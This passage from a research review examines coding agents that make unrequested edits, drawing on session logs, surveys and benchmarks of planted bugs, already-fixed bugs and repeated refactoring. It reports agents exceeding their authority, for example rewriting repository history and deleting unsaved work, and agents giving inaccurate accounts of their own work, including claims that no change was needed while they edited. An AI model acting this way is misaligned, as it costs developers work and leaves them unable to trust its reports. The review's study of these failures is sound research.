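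On the command line, half of all episodes involved a broken constraint. Tang and colleagues found the same difference when they looked only at SpecStory sessions, so it does not come from mixing two datasets. When an episode harmed the system, the damage also reached beyond the code more often on the command line, for example to a live website or the wrong branch of the repository.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes per developer message fell, and so did overreach's share of those episodes. The shares of constraint violations and of agents' inaccurate reports about their own work both rose. The trend in overreach is mildly encouraging, but part of the overall fall in episodes may only reflect the shift to the command line, where developers complain less. Within command-line sessions, the decline in overreach's share was too small to distinguish from chance. The logs also end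 three months before Anthropic cut most of Claude Code's system prompt, so they can't show whether the cut brought any of the overreach back.

After a session that contained an episode, the next session in the same repository contained one 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without one. Each symptom was also followed by the same symptom more often than chance would predict. This pattern is consistent with agents repeating a standard that a developer has already rejected, but it may also arise because some developers complain more than others.

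### How the episodes ended

In 90.5% of episodes, the developer lost only time and trust. Eleven episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, and in most of those the agent exceeded its authority. One agent, for example, rewrote a project's history and deleted work the developer had not yet saved to it.

Only 9.33% of episodes had a visible resolution, because developers report failures more readily than successes. Of those episodes, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected in 91.49%, the developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%. The 91.49% share is largely a result of the method. A problem normally enters the data because a developer objected, so if an agent removes its own needless class before anyone notices, no episode is recorded.

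Developers took over more often after overreach, in 13.33% of visible resolutions. Tang and colleagues suggest this is because clicking "undo" is easier than explaining in a prompt which changes to reverse. This is plausible, but if overreach was visibly resolved about as often as other problems were, the figure rests on only about 20 cases. It also leaves out any developer who clicked "undo" without mentioning it.

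### Interruptions, pushback and discarded code

By September 2026 the SWE-chat dataset had grown to almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories. Baumann and colleagues report that Claude Code users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back after it had finished in about 46%, so they objected in some way in half of all turns. The agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns.

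Baumann and colleagues count corrections, rejections and reports that something doesn't work as pushback. A developer who points out a data field the agent overlooked has pushed back, although the agent did too little, so the figure doesn't mean that half of all turns contain unwanted code. The definition also greatly affects the count. Tang and colleagues found only about 5 episodes per 100 messages on the command line, partly because they recorded only problems that held the developer up and could treat several objections as one episode.

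Baumann and colleagues also replayed every edit the agent made and compared the result with what the developer eventually committed. Of the lines agents wrote, 59.4% survived. Developers deleted 29.8%, and either the agent or the developer rewrote most of the rest. In a manual check of 100 deletions, 92 had not reappeared in the commit in any form, so developers had usually discarded the code rather than moved it.

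This measure detects silent deletions, which a study of complaints cannot. But developers also delete code because it is wrong, they were only experimenting, or they changed their minds. Surviving code may be unwanted too. If a developer commits the exporter interface because removing it is too much work, all of its lines count as surviving. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, 65.0% of its lines survived, compared with 55.9% where the developer wrote part of the code. Baumann and colleagues caution that the higher rate could reflect better code or less careful review.

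In the April release, 44.3% of agent code had survived. Better agents may explain part of the rise to 59.4%, but the two samples are not very comparable because the number of repositories more than tripled between the releases and Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to 69%.

Some of the missing code would have been useful. Baumann and colleagues ran a security scanner on the files before and after each commit. Commits written almost entirely by agents introduced 0.47 detectable vulnerabilities per 1,000 added lines, compared with 0.12 for code that people wrote themselves. The kinds of project may differ, but agents' extra checks do not come with safer code overall.

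The sample probably makes agents look better than they are, because a session's log never reaches the public repository if the developer abandons all of its output. *AgentLogs* (2026) criticises SWE-chat for this bias towards successful sessions and presents a newer dataset of agents that run on GitHub's servers, nearly all of them Copilot. The dataset records every command and edit, including 28 million tool calls. Researchers could use it to study unrequested changes on tasks that developers assigned in their ordinary work.

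### Extras that nobody complains about

A count of complaints leaves out many unrequested actions. Tang and colleagues discarded about 2,060 records because the agent had done something unrequested but the developer showed no dissatisfaction, which is more than the 1,640 episodes of overreach they kept. Some of those developers were probably pleased, some probably did not notice, and others may have removed the change themselves. The true number of unrequested actions is probably higher still, because they instructed the model that did the first reading not to record refactoring the agent had started on its own.

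*Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), an older observational study of developers working with an agent, comes closer to giving a rate. The agent made unsolicited changes after 38% of the prompts that did not ask for any change to the code. The slides example shows the same fault, which Cursor users had also complained about in Claude 3.7. Participants rejected only 10% of the agent's code changes, but they usually preferred to refine its work, so not rejecting a change is weak evidence that they wanted all of it. The 38% excludes extras that came with a requested change, and agents have changed a lot since the study.

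Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ParanoiaEval*, did not rely on complaints at all. They searched 18,922 sessions of routine development for defensive work that the available facts had already made unnecessary. Several language models flagged 6,078 stretches of work, and two experts read every one and kept the 5,574 that both considered excessive. They sorted these into 44 recurring situations, including:

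- null checks on values that the rest of the program guarantees
- retries and settings in a script that will run once
- backup copies of files whose history the project already keeps
- a full test run when the project's server will run the same tests automatically

In a dataset of about the same size, Luo and colleagues found about 14 times as many cases as Tang and colleagues attributed to default-driven override. The two counts measure different things, and much of the work that Luo and colleagues describe, such as repeated testing, takes time but adds nothing to the patch. The 5,574 cases also can't be read as 29% of sessions having the problem, since one session can contain several cases. The experts judged what was necessary on the developer's behalf, and some developers might have welcomed the backup.

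Luo and colleagues later asked 20 experienced developers to rate 800 agent runs from a benchmark they built around these situations. Every run had completed its task, but half contained unnecessary defensive work. Developers rated those runs 2.58 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.85 for the rest. They would still have accepted 38% of the runs with unnecessary work unchanged, compared with 78% of the rest. In a real session, the log would contain no complaint about the unnecessary work in that 38%.

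### What developers report when asked

Surveys can reach developers who said nothing in the chat. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Of these, 41% said they often encountered over-engineered solutions, and the same share often saw agents claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken. Sixty-five percent had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time. One developer complained that the agent "adds so many lines of code per change" that it created more work than it saved.

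When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in while an agent is working, 51% said the agent had changed more than they requested and 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. These figures are not directly comparable with the much lower 10.20% for overreach because they are shares of developers, and a developer who has stopped an agent for this reason a few times can tick the same box as one who does it daily.

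Half of the respondents admitted that they sometimes approve code they do not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, which also helps explain why so much excess goes unmentioned. Other developers, in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), felt they had to spend time reviewing all the code again after every fix, in case the agent had made unnecessary changes elsewhere.

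Wu and colleagues recruited volunteers mainly through LinkedIn and a paid survey platform, and nearly two thirds lived in the United States. They kept 203 of the 583 submissions and discarded the rest as incomplete, rushed, duplicated or otherwise suspect. The percentages therefore describe these 203 people better than developers in general. The 65% who noticed bloat are also a broader group than those who received code they had not requested, because using agents to build more features also makes a codebase more complex.

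## Controlled experiments on small repairs and finished code

Session logs can't show how much of a patch was necessary, because nobody knows the smallest patch that would have met the request. Researchers therefore plant a bug in working code, so that reversing it is the smallest fix, or give an agent code that needs no change. Models over-edit in both kinds of experiment. Researchers have also tested some explanations for this behaviour by varying the instructions.

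### Planted bugs

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, started from 400 Python functions in BigCodeBench, a public collection of programming problems with reference solutions and tests. The functions average about ten lines. The researchers planted one bug in 232 of them and two in the other 168, using a fixed list of small changes such as turning `<` into `<=`, reversing a sort order or removing `not` from a condition. They kept a damaged function only if it failed its tests. Half of the fixes change a single token (a word, number or symbol in the code), and none touches more than two lines.

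Each model received the problem description and the damaged function, with the request "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function." Zhu and colleagues counted the tokens that the model had inserted, deleted or replaced, and divided the count by the length of the longer version. If `d` is this distance between two versions of a function, the excess edit distance is:

```
excess = d(buggy code, model's repair) − d(buggy code, known fix)
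```

Suppose a buggy function has 100 tokens and the known fix replaces one of them, a distance of 0.01. A model makes the same replacement but also adds 25 tokens of input checks. That is 26 edits in a function that now has 125 tokens, a distance of 0.21, so the excess is 0.20. An excess of 0.5 would mean that the model had roughly doubled the function's length. The count ignores comments and formatting, and the averages cover only repairs that pass the tests, so a model can't improve its score by leaving the bug in place.

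The researchers also measured added cognitive complexity, a score that rises when code gains branches and nested blocks. Even a short patch can make a function harder to follow.

### Sixty lines for a one-line bug

One of the functions has an off-by-one error that can be fixed by changing one line. Zhu and colleagues confirmed that this patch passes all five of the function's tests. GPT-5.4 instead deleted five lines and inserted 60. The new code validates the inputs, converts data types, filters out missing values and resamples a curve, and it passes the same five tests.

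Some of these checks might help in a program that receives messy data, and five tests can't rule that out. But a developer who wanted a boundary error fixed has to find the correction among 60 new lines and decide whether the resampling is safe. The bug doesn't require a rewrite. Zhu and colleagues gave the same function to 20 models, five times each. Among the models whose repairs all passed, the median number of inserted lines per model ranged from 2 to 60.

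The table shows six of the models tested on the full set. All except Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reasoning switched on, and none is a current model.

| Model | Repairs that pass | Excess, plain request | Excess, told to preserve code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.3% | 0.438 | 0.228 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 0.395 | 0.226 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.3% | 0.299 | 0.159 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 0.278 | 0.198 |
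| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.4% | 0.119 | 0.073 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2% | 0.075 | 0.059 |

A high pass rate is a poor indicator of restraint. GPT-5.5 repaired 82.3% of the functions, and Mistral Medium repaired 80.2% with less than half the excess.

In this experiment Claude 3.5 Sonnet over-edits more than twice as much as 3.7, which is surprising because some Cursor users went back to 3.5 when 3.7 overstepped. Reasoning may account for part of the gap, but many of the users' complaints were about unrequested tasks and files, which can't be detected by a test where the model repairs one function.

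### Telling models to preserve the code

Zhu and colleagues then repeated the experiment with "but keep as much of the original code as possible" added to the request. Across 50 combinations of model and settings, the average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131, equivalent to a drop from about 25 surplus tokens to about 15 in the 100-token function. Added complexity fell by 26.6%. The share of repairs that passed rose from 81.5% to 83.7%, so the surplus code had not been helping the models pass the tests. Anthropic reported a similar result for its Fable 5.1 instruction but gave no figures.

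The models that over-edited most also improved most. GPT-5.5 nearly halved its excess, while Claude Opus 4.7 had little excess to cut. Stricter wording reduced the excess further in a small follow-up with one open model, Qwen3-14B. The standard clause cut that model's excess from 0.123 to 0.074, and a limit of three edited lines cut it to 0.024, with about as many repairs passing as under the plain request. However, these results come from ten-line functions, and similar prompts barely help with patches to whole repositories.

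Zhu and colleagues compared some models with and without reasoning and found mixed effects. With the plain request, reasoning slightly reduced excess editing in most of these models, but GPT-5.5 added noticeably more complexity when reasoning. With the preservation clause, reasoning made Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 more faithful to the original code and DeepSeek V3.2 less faithful.

In a family of Qwen models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), larger models repaired more functions, but excess editing rose from 0.108 in the second-largest model to 0.127 in the largest. Developers therefore can't count on a bigger model, or on more thinking, to produce a smaller diff.

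### Which bugs lead to rewrites, and what models add

Zhu and colleagues made five damaged versions of each function and gave all 2,000 to five models. Of the 10,000 repairs, 8,195 passed. About a third of those had no excess, and 530 (6%) had an excess of 0.5 or more. Some over-editing is therefore normal, but drastic rewrites are uncommon.

Errors in slices, which select part of a list, led to the most rewriting, with an average excess of 0.353. Errors in list positions came next (0.244), followed by reversed sort orders, wrong comparisons and inverted conditions. Inverted conditions led to the most added complexity.

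In the CSV export, this would be a loop over `customers[1:]`, which silently leaves out the first customer. Deleting `[1:]` fixes it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a slip like this looks ambiguous to a model, which could take it for a missing check for empty lists or generally careless input handling. Difficulty is not the reason, since models repaired 87.4% of the slice errors, more than any other kind of bug in the comparison. But slice errors were only 3 of the 568 bugs in the original set, so their first place may depend on very few functions.

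GPT-5.5 then sorted the 530 largest rewrites into five patterns. A repair can show several at once.

| Pattern | Share | Share without GPT-5.5's own repairs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive generalization | 64.2% | 53.0% | Handling for JSON text, lists and single values, where the fix was one condition |
| Data-flow rewrite | 63.2% | 69.7% | New dictionaries and loops in place of a simple count |
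| Contract drift | 34.7% | 29.7% | One JSON array in the output file instead of one record per line |
| Feature accretion | 23.6% | 30.0% | A legend, a grid and extra curves on a plot |
| Dependency fallback | 3.2% | 0.9% | A built-in word list in case the real one is missing |

Contract drift is probably the most dangerous of these, although only the third most common. The repair passed every test, but a program that reads the output file line by line will fail on a single JSON array.

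Defensive generalization is defensive code plus support for kinds of input that nobody mentioned. It is more common in larger repairs. GPT-5.5 found it in 14% of repairs with an excess of up to 0.1, and in about two thirds of those with an excess of 0.5 or more. It is also more common in GPT-5.5's own rewrites, which make up about 40% of the 530, than in those by other models.

A model that grades its own repairs could distort these figures, so the researchers had five models label a sample of 500. Their labels agreed well on every pattern except contract drift, where agreement was only moderate.

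### Human checks and the limits of short functions

To test whether excess edit distance measures something developers care about, Zhu and colleagues showed three programmers 100 pairs of passing repairs, hiding which models had written them. For each pair, the programmers chose the repair that was easier to review and the one that was more faithful to the original. The repair with the lower excess edit distance was the majority's choice 94.8% of the time for ease of review and 96.9% for faithfulness. The repair that added less complexity was the majority's choice only about 70% of the time.

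A separate reviewer read 100 repairs with a high excess and judged that 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were reasonable alternative fixes and 4 were unclear. The measure is therefore reliable on average, but about one in six repairs with a high excess may be legitimate. The studies were small, and the three programmers were acquaintances of the researchers.

The set-up also differs from ordinary work. Real bugs are often badly placed or have several causes, and the best fix may not be the smallest. The models had no harness and returned the whole function as text, so rewriting a line took no more steps than copying it. An agent with an editing tool has to specify each replacement, which might discourage rewrites. The word "complete" in the request could also suggest that the function is unfinished.

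*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) tested models on 5,751 programs in which language models had planted up to four single-line bugs. Its main measure is precision, the share of edited lines that the fix needed, with an allowance of two extra lines per bug. GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests on 76.1% of the programs with a precision of 39.7%, so about three in five of the lines it edited were unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed almost as many with a precision of 71.8%. The researchers had told every model to make minimal edits. Without that instruction, GPT-5.1-Codex's precision fell below 20%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by 40 percentage points. These scores somewhat understate the models' performance, because the researchers had removed 1,838 programs that nearly all the models repaired perfectly.

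When the researchers also gave some models the tests, the error messages and up to three attempts, the models repaired more programs, but their precision did not improve. Claude Code, a full harness, reached only about 50% precision. Over-editing is therefore not just a side effect of returning a function as text.

Defensive code was much rarer here than in Zhu and colleagues' study, which reports 64.2%. When the researchers read repairs that passed with unneeded edits, they attributed 66.8% of the edits to changes in correct code and only 9.8% to redundant checks. The gap is less surprising given that Zhu and colleagues' figure describes only the largest rewrites, counts a repair under every pattern it shows, and comes from models that were free to edit as they liked.

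Newer models are somewhat more precise. On a harder set with longer bugs, *Precise Debugging Benchmark* reports precision of 77.8% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 60.9% for GPT-5.5. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) measured 61.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol on single-line bugs. They also asked the model to fix 1,512 correct programs. It left 48.0% unchanged, and 9.3% of the programs failed their tests afterwards.

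### Bugs that somebody has already fixed

The same situation arises in ordinary maintenance when a bug report stays open after somebody has fixed the bug. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) reproduced it at ETH Zurich in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*. For 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from Python projects, they applied the correct fix before giving the agent the original report. The agent could add tests, comments or documentation, but any change to working code counted as a failure.

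Five models running in their vendors' harnesses made unneeded changes in 35% to 65% of cases with the full project history available, including a recent commit that contained the fix. An ETH SRI web page reported worse results for an earlier version of the experiment, which used a different sample of tasks and in which no model scored significantly above 50%.

Gloaguen and colleagues then varied the instructions for two of the models. The percentages show how often each model left the fixed code alone.

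| Instruction added to the bug report | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the codebase to address the task | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug; if it is gone, report that and change nothing | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Sonnet 4.6 often changed the code even after recognizing that the bug was already fixed. The instructions in the last two rows both make the agent check whether the bug still exists, and it acknowledged that the bug was gone about equally often under each (79.5% and 81.0% of runs). But it left the code alone much more often when the instruction also said that changing nothing was acceptable. Even with the bare report, it acknowledged the existing fix in about a quarter of the runs in which it went on to edit.

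Sonnet 4.6's unneeded edits seldom addressed the reported bug. In 87% of the runs with such edits, it fixed some other problem. In 47%, at least one edit had no effect on what the program did, although the model that classified the runs applied this label more readily than people did. More thinking made almost no difference to how often GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone. It did so in 61.5% of cases at the lowest effort setting and 65.8% at the highest, a gap small enough to be chance.

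In *Coding Agents Aren't Broken. The Instructions Are*, Seven argues from the earlier results that the people writing the prompts are mainly at fault. He compares the agent to a junior engineer told to fix a bug who feels that returning without a change would be failing the assignment. He advises asking whether any change is warranted before requesting one. This is good advice for stale bug reports, and the table supports it.

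Permission to leave the code unchanged can also make agents miss needed fixes, a drawback that Seven does not discuss. Gloaguen and colleagues also prepared 150 tasks in which a weaker model had already tried and failed to fix the bug, so the code still needed fixing. Given only the report, Sonnet 4.6 wrongly left the code alone in 70.7% of these cases, and GPT-5.4 mini did so in 77.3%. With permission to change nothing, those rates rose to 81.3% and 93.6%.

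Sonnet 4.6 thus held back from editing about as often when the existing fix was wrong as when it was right. The comparison is rough because the 150 tasks were harder than average, but it suggests that much of the model's apparent restraint comes from trusting anything that looks like a fix. An instruction can make an agent edit less, but it doesn't make the agent better at telling finished code from broken code.

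### Asking for the same refactor ten times

Refactoring has no obvious end, since a developer can always ask for cleaner code. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026) used this to test whether agents stop by themselves. The researchers used 60 Java programs that were already in good shape: 50 single-file textbook algorithms and 10 highly graded student projects of about 1,400 to 2,100 lines. For ten turns, a language model playing the developer asked the agent to refactor further, under instructions not to say what to change or why.

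With five models, this produced 3,000 turns. The agent left the code unchanged in only 454 of them (15%). A sensible agent might make one round of improvements and then decline to make more, since complexity and other standard warning signs of poor code quality fell sharply after the first turn and barely moved afterwards. The links between classes, which make code harder to change, kept increasing.

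The table gives averages for the 50 algorithms. Churn is the number of lines the agent added, deleted or changed before its first turn without an edit, as a multiple of the original program's length. Extractions move code into new functions or classes, and inlinings do the reverse.

| Model | First turn without an edit | Churn before it | Extractions | Inlinings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 3 | 9.4× | 1.4 | 0.1 |
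| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 5 | 8.2× | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | near 10 | 9.5× | 8.0 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | near 10 | 20.5× | 6.3 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | none in ten turns | 31.0× | 11.4 | 1.1 |

The multiples are large partly because the programs are tiny, some only 13 lines long. On the student projects, churn was between 0.5 and 0.9 times the original size, which is still a lot of rewriting for highly graded code. The growth is harder to dismiss, because every model extracted far more than it inlined. On the student projects, GPT-5.5 averaged 22.6 extractions against 0.1 inlinings. Some imbalance is natural, since clean code has little to inline at the start. But by the fifth or sixth turn the agent could have consolidated its own additions, and it mostly kept adding.

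Agents also resumed editing after they had stopped. Opus 4.8 stopped earliest on the algorithms, but its later edits came to 6.7 times the original code, the most of any model. When agents did decline, many gave sensible replies, saying that the code was already clean or asking the developer for a concrete goal.

Jiang and colleagues also report that agents often edited the code in the same turn as saying that no change was needed. On the student projects, Opus 4.8 did this in 71.7% of the turns with such a statement. The evidence for this result is much weaker than for the others, because the researchers found the statements with a keyword detector that has a precision of 0.72, meaning that 72% of the turns it flagged had no edits. The other 28%, about 170 turns, are detector errors by that standard, but they are also the turns that the researchers count as contradictions. Some may be real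 contradictions, while in others the agent may have made a legitimate edit and then remarked that the rest of the file was already clean. Someone would have to read the turns to tell which are which.

The simulated developer is deliberately a worst case. Few people ask for the same refactor ten times without giving a reason, though someone who can't read the code might. Agents also kept editing in every other version Jiang and colleagues tried, including one where the developer gave concrete directions and one that used large open-source projects instead of small programs. The researchers did not check whether the programs still worked after ten rounds.

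### Separating the explanations

Zhu and colleagues suggest that models aim by default for a robust solution instead of the smallest patch. If so, the models would be imposing their own standard in the full sense. The 60-line repair looks like an example, and the defensive code in nearly two thirds of the largest rewrites is also consistent with this explanation.

Much of the other evidence does not point to a preference for robustness. Data-flow rewrites are about as common, and they replace one working method with another without making the code safer. Adding a grid to a plot doesn't make the code more robust either. The refactoring experiment also counts against any single fixed standard, because an agent with one could stop once the code met it. Instead, GPT-5.4 removed an average of 13 elements per program that it had added in earlier turns. Robustness is better seen as one habit among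 several, stronger in some models than in others.

The models may instead treat a bug report as a request to improve the code, when the developer only wants the bug fixed. The instructions that made models edit less are evidence for this, but not conclusive. A model with a strong tendency to write robust code might also edit less when told to, so the preservation clause can't distinguish between the two explanations.

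The ETH Zurich comparison does better, because the agent acknowledged equally often under both instructions that the bug was gone, and the instructions differed mainly in whether changing nothing counted as success. Misjudging the task also explains why agents treat questions as orders, which Cursor users complained about. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) has a grading rule that treats "Why is this slow?" as a request for a diagnosis, so an agent that optimises the function has skipped the developer's decision about whether the fix is worth making.

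Correcting the misunderstanding solves only part of the problem. About two thirds of the excess remained after Zhu and colleagues added the preservation clause, and most of GPT-5.1-Codex's edits were still unnecessary when it was told to keep them minimal. Some of what remains may come from models that understand the task but can't find the bug precisely enough to leave the rest of the code alone.

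Jiang and colleagues favour a third explanation, that the agent is complying with a user who keeps asking. They connect this with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users even when the users are wrong. Repeated requests can't explain the results of the other experiments, where the model received only one. Even in their own experiment, the user asked for a refactor every time, so the agent was at least doing what it had been told. They had no comparison group in which the developer asked for changes only if the code still needed them, and the ETH Zurich results suggest that such an instruction would make a difference. Their best evidence for compliance is that Opus 4.8, after leaving the code alone in one turn, started editing again when the developer repeated the request, even though the code hadn't changed.

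Training may cause all of these habits, since a reward for passing tests is the same for a one-line fix and a 60-line one. When Zhu and colleagues trained a small model to maximise correctness alone, its excess was 0.189. With a reward that also penalised surplus edits, the excess was 0.050 and slightly more repairs passed. In *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), training a 7-billion-parameter model on correctness alone raised its pass rate on Python bugs from 86.3% to 89.8%, but the share of repairs that were both correct and no larger than the reference fix fell from 60.7% to 47.4%. Zhan and colleagues found that similar training made a small model more likely to alter correct programs. These experiments show that test-only rewards can cause over-editing, but not how much of it they cause in Claude or GPT, because commercial models go through much more varied training.

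## What the extra code in whole patches is for

Researchers can count surplus code exactly by planting bugs, but only in very short programs. In whole repositories, agents' patches also look far too big. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) compared successful patches from 28 automated repair systems with developers' patches for the same problems. The problems came from SWE-bench Verified, the collection of Python bug reports that the ETH Zurich researchers also used. All 28 systems changed more lines than the developers did, and the median system changed 2.2 times as many. The median system's patches also added 44% more branching to the code, which made them harder to follow.

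A patch may be twice as long because the agent surrounded the fix with needless checks, or because it added tests that the maintainers would have asked for anyway, and size alone doesn't show which. One system, built on the model GLM 4.6, averaged more than 150 times the developers' line count, but 320 of its 341 successful patches included edits to tests or scripts for reproducing the bug.

### Removing one block at a time

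Goel and colleagues tried to separate these cases by measuring necessity precision, the share of a patch's blocks that are needed to pass the tests. A block is either a run of adjacent changed lines or a new file. The team graded 7,660 successful patches that 18 models wrote in GitHub's Copilot CLI.

Suppose a patch for the CSV export has eight blocks, one of which checks that the customer list is not `None`. Removing any of the other seven makes a test fail, but removing the check does not. The patch scores 7/8, or 0.875.

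A patch with only one block of code automatically scores 1 for its code, because removing the block removes the whole fix. On SWE-bench Verified, 56% of the agents' patches and half of the developers' patches had only one block, which raises both averages.

Of the 7,660 patches, 6,728 solved tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The other 932 came from DeepSWE, whose 113 tasks are longer, span five programming languages and require the agent to build a new feature. Developers also write code that no test needs, so the researchers graded the developers' patches the same way.

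| | SWE-bench Verified | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Extra edits that are tests | 61% | 26% |
| Extra edits that are documentation | 13% | 12% |
| Extra edits that are code | 21% | 58% |
| Code necessity, agents | 0.887 | 0.797 |
| Code necessity, developers | 0.864 | 0.785 |

"Code necessity" is necessity precision for blocks of code alone, leaving out tests, documentation and comments.

### Small fixes and new features

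On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did, close to the figure that Luo and colleagues found. The ratio falls to 1.09 without test files and to 0.86 for code alone, so the typical model wrote slightly less code than the developers. The 2.33 is also an unfair comparison because it includes the agent's tests but not the developers' tests, which the benchmark stores separately.

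The 61% figure also shows only where the extra lines went, not whether they were worth having. SWE-bench restores the original test files before it grades a patch, so an agent's tests usually can't affect the result, and Goel and colleagues count all of those tests as extra.

On average, 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded. Only patches with at least two code blocks can contain unneeded ones, and in those patches the share was about a quarter for agents and slightly more for developers. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than developers, and three, all versions of Gemini Flash, left significantly more. On the longer DeepSWE tasks, roughly a fifth of the code was unneeded for both agents and developers.

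Some of the agents' good results on SWE-bench Verified may come from memory. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) warns that the benchmark is increasingly contaminated, so models may have seen the tasks or their solutions in training. A model that remembers the developer's fix can write one just as compact. But agents also matched developers on DeepSWE, whose tasks are original, so memory is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

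A model's success rate is a poor predictor of how much unneeded code it leaves. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved almost the same share of SWE-bench Verified (80.6% and 81.4%), but Sonnet left 0.34 unneeded code blocks per task and Gemini left 1.23. On DeepSWE, the models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code.

The harness made little difference. When Goel and colleagues ran some of the same models in Claude Code, VS Code and Codex, average code necessity stayed within 0.02 of the Copilot CLI result. This suggests that most of the surplus code comes from the model, although the harnesses may give similar instructions.

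The agent usually wrote the unneeded code as part of what it considered the solution. The researchers traced each block to the step in which the agent wrote it, and a language model labelled the purpose of most steps. Of the 3,987 unneeded blocks, 83% came from steps in which the agent was writing the fix, and only 154 came from steps in which it was exploring or reproducing the problem. One would expect this if the agent were applying its own standard. A harness that deletes forgotten print statements would therefore remove little of this code.

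### What the unneeded blocks do

Tests cover only some of a program's behaviour, so the researchers had GPT-6.1 Sol write small scripts that call the changed code and print the results. They ran each script on the agent's full patch, on the same patch with one unneeded block removed, and on the developer's patch. Removing the block changed the output for 89% of the 3,559 unneeded blocks they checked. For example, the program might raise or suppress an error for an input close to those in the tests. A reviewer therefore can't skip these blocks on the assumption that they have no effect.

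| Effect of removing a block that no test needs | Share |
|---|---|
| The program now behaves like the developer's version | 44.6% |
| The program no longer behaves like the developer's version | 35.5% |
| No difference on any input tried | 11.5% |
| Mixed results, or unlike the developer's version either way | 8.5% |

In the first row, the agent changed something the developer left alone. In the second, the agent and the developer made the same change, and no test covered it.

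Goel and colleagues then applied a stricter check, which counts a block as needed if a test needs it or if it changes behaviour in the same way as the developer's patch. Under this check, code necessity rises to 0.925 for agents and 0.970 for developers, so the agents go from leading by 2.3 percentage points to trailing by 4.5. Twelve models score significantly below the developers and none above.

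Much of the reversal arises because the check uses the developer's patch as the standard. All 363 of the developers' untested blocks that changed behaviour therefore counted as needed. An agent's block counted as needed only if the developer had made the same choice, which was true of 1,263 of the 3,151 that changed behaviour. If an agent sensibly handles an empty date but the developer never considered empty dates, the agent's code doesn't count as needed.

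If every block that changes behaviour counts as needed, agents again score slightly higher than developers (0.978 against 0.970), but this rule counts even behaviour that nobody wanted. Whether agents leave more unneeded code than developers therefore depends on how far the developer's choices define what the task needed. The 44.6% figure is more informative because it measures how often untested agent code does something that the developer chose not to do or never thought of.

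### Why untested code may still be wanted

The tests reveal little about what people want, as the developers' own patches show. Developers wrote 1,317 blocks of code for the SWE-bench Verified tasks, but only two thirds of them were needed to pass the tests. In a sample from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with larger patches, about half of the developers' code was needed. The developers presumably had reasons for writing most of the rest.

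OpenAI explains in an analysis of coding benchmarks that open-source issues and patches come out of long exchanges between contributors and maintainers. The description, the merged code and the tests therefore don't always match. A maintainer may ask the developer in the discussion to handle a related case, and the developer may do so without writing a test for it.

If the tests for the CSV export include only customers without commas in their names, a block that puts quotation marks around names with commas will count as unneeded, even though those names would break the file without it. Documentation will also count as unneeded, because removing it can't make a test fail.

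### Why needed code may still be over-engineered

The method can also count unnecessary code as needed. Suppose an agent adds the `Exporter` parent class in one block, `CsvExporter` in another and a call to it in a third. Removing any one of them makes the program crash, so all three count as needed and the patch scores 1, although a plain function would have worked. A 60-line block also counts as needed if a test depends on just one of its lines.

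Goel and colleagues acknowledge that groups of blocks may be removable together even when no single block is removable alone. Necessity precision therefore measures over-editing better than it measures over-engineering. An agent with a score of 0.887 may still choose needlessly complicated designs.

Comparing whole solutions can reveal such designs. Wang, Yang and colleagues (*Position*, 2026) took successful patches from SWE-bench Verified and removed tests, new files and everything that was not Python. Where the agent's patch was still longer than the developer's, they asked GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 to explain why. The extra length of a patch could have more than one cause.

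| Cause of the extra length | Share of longer patches |
|---|---|
| Wordier code for the same fix | about 60% |
| Changes beyond the request | 50–65% |
| Defensive code | 20–30% |
| Excessive comments and documentation | 20–30% |
| Unnecessary abstraction or structure | about 10% |

Defensive code and abstraction, which people usually complain about, are less common here than plain wordiness. But the 10% for abstraction is probably too low, because agents often put new classes in new files, which the researchers had removed. The instructions also pushed the two models towards finding fault by describing the developer's patch as minimal and optimal and requiring at least one reason for the extra length. The models therefore couldn't answer that the longer patch was better. Wang and colleagues report no human check of the labels.

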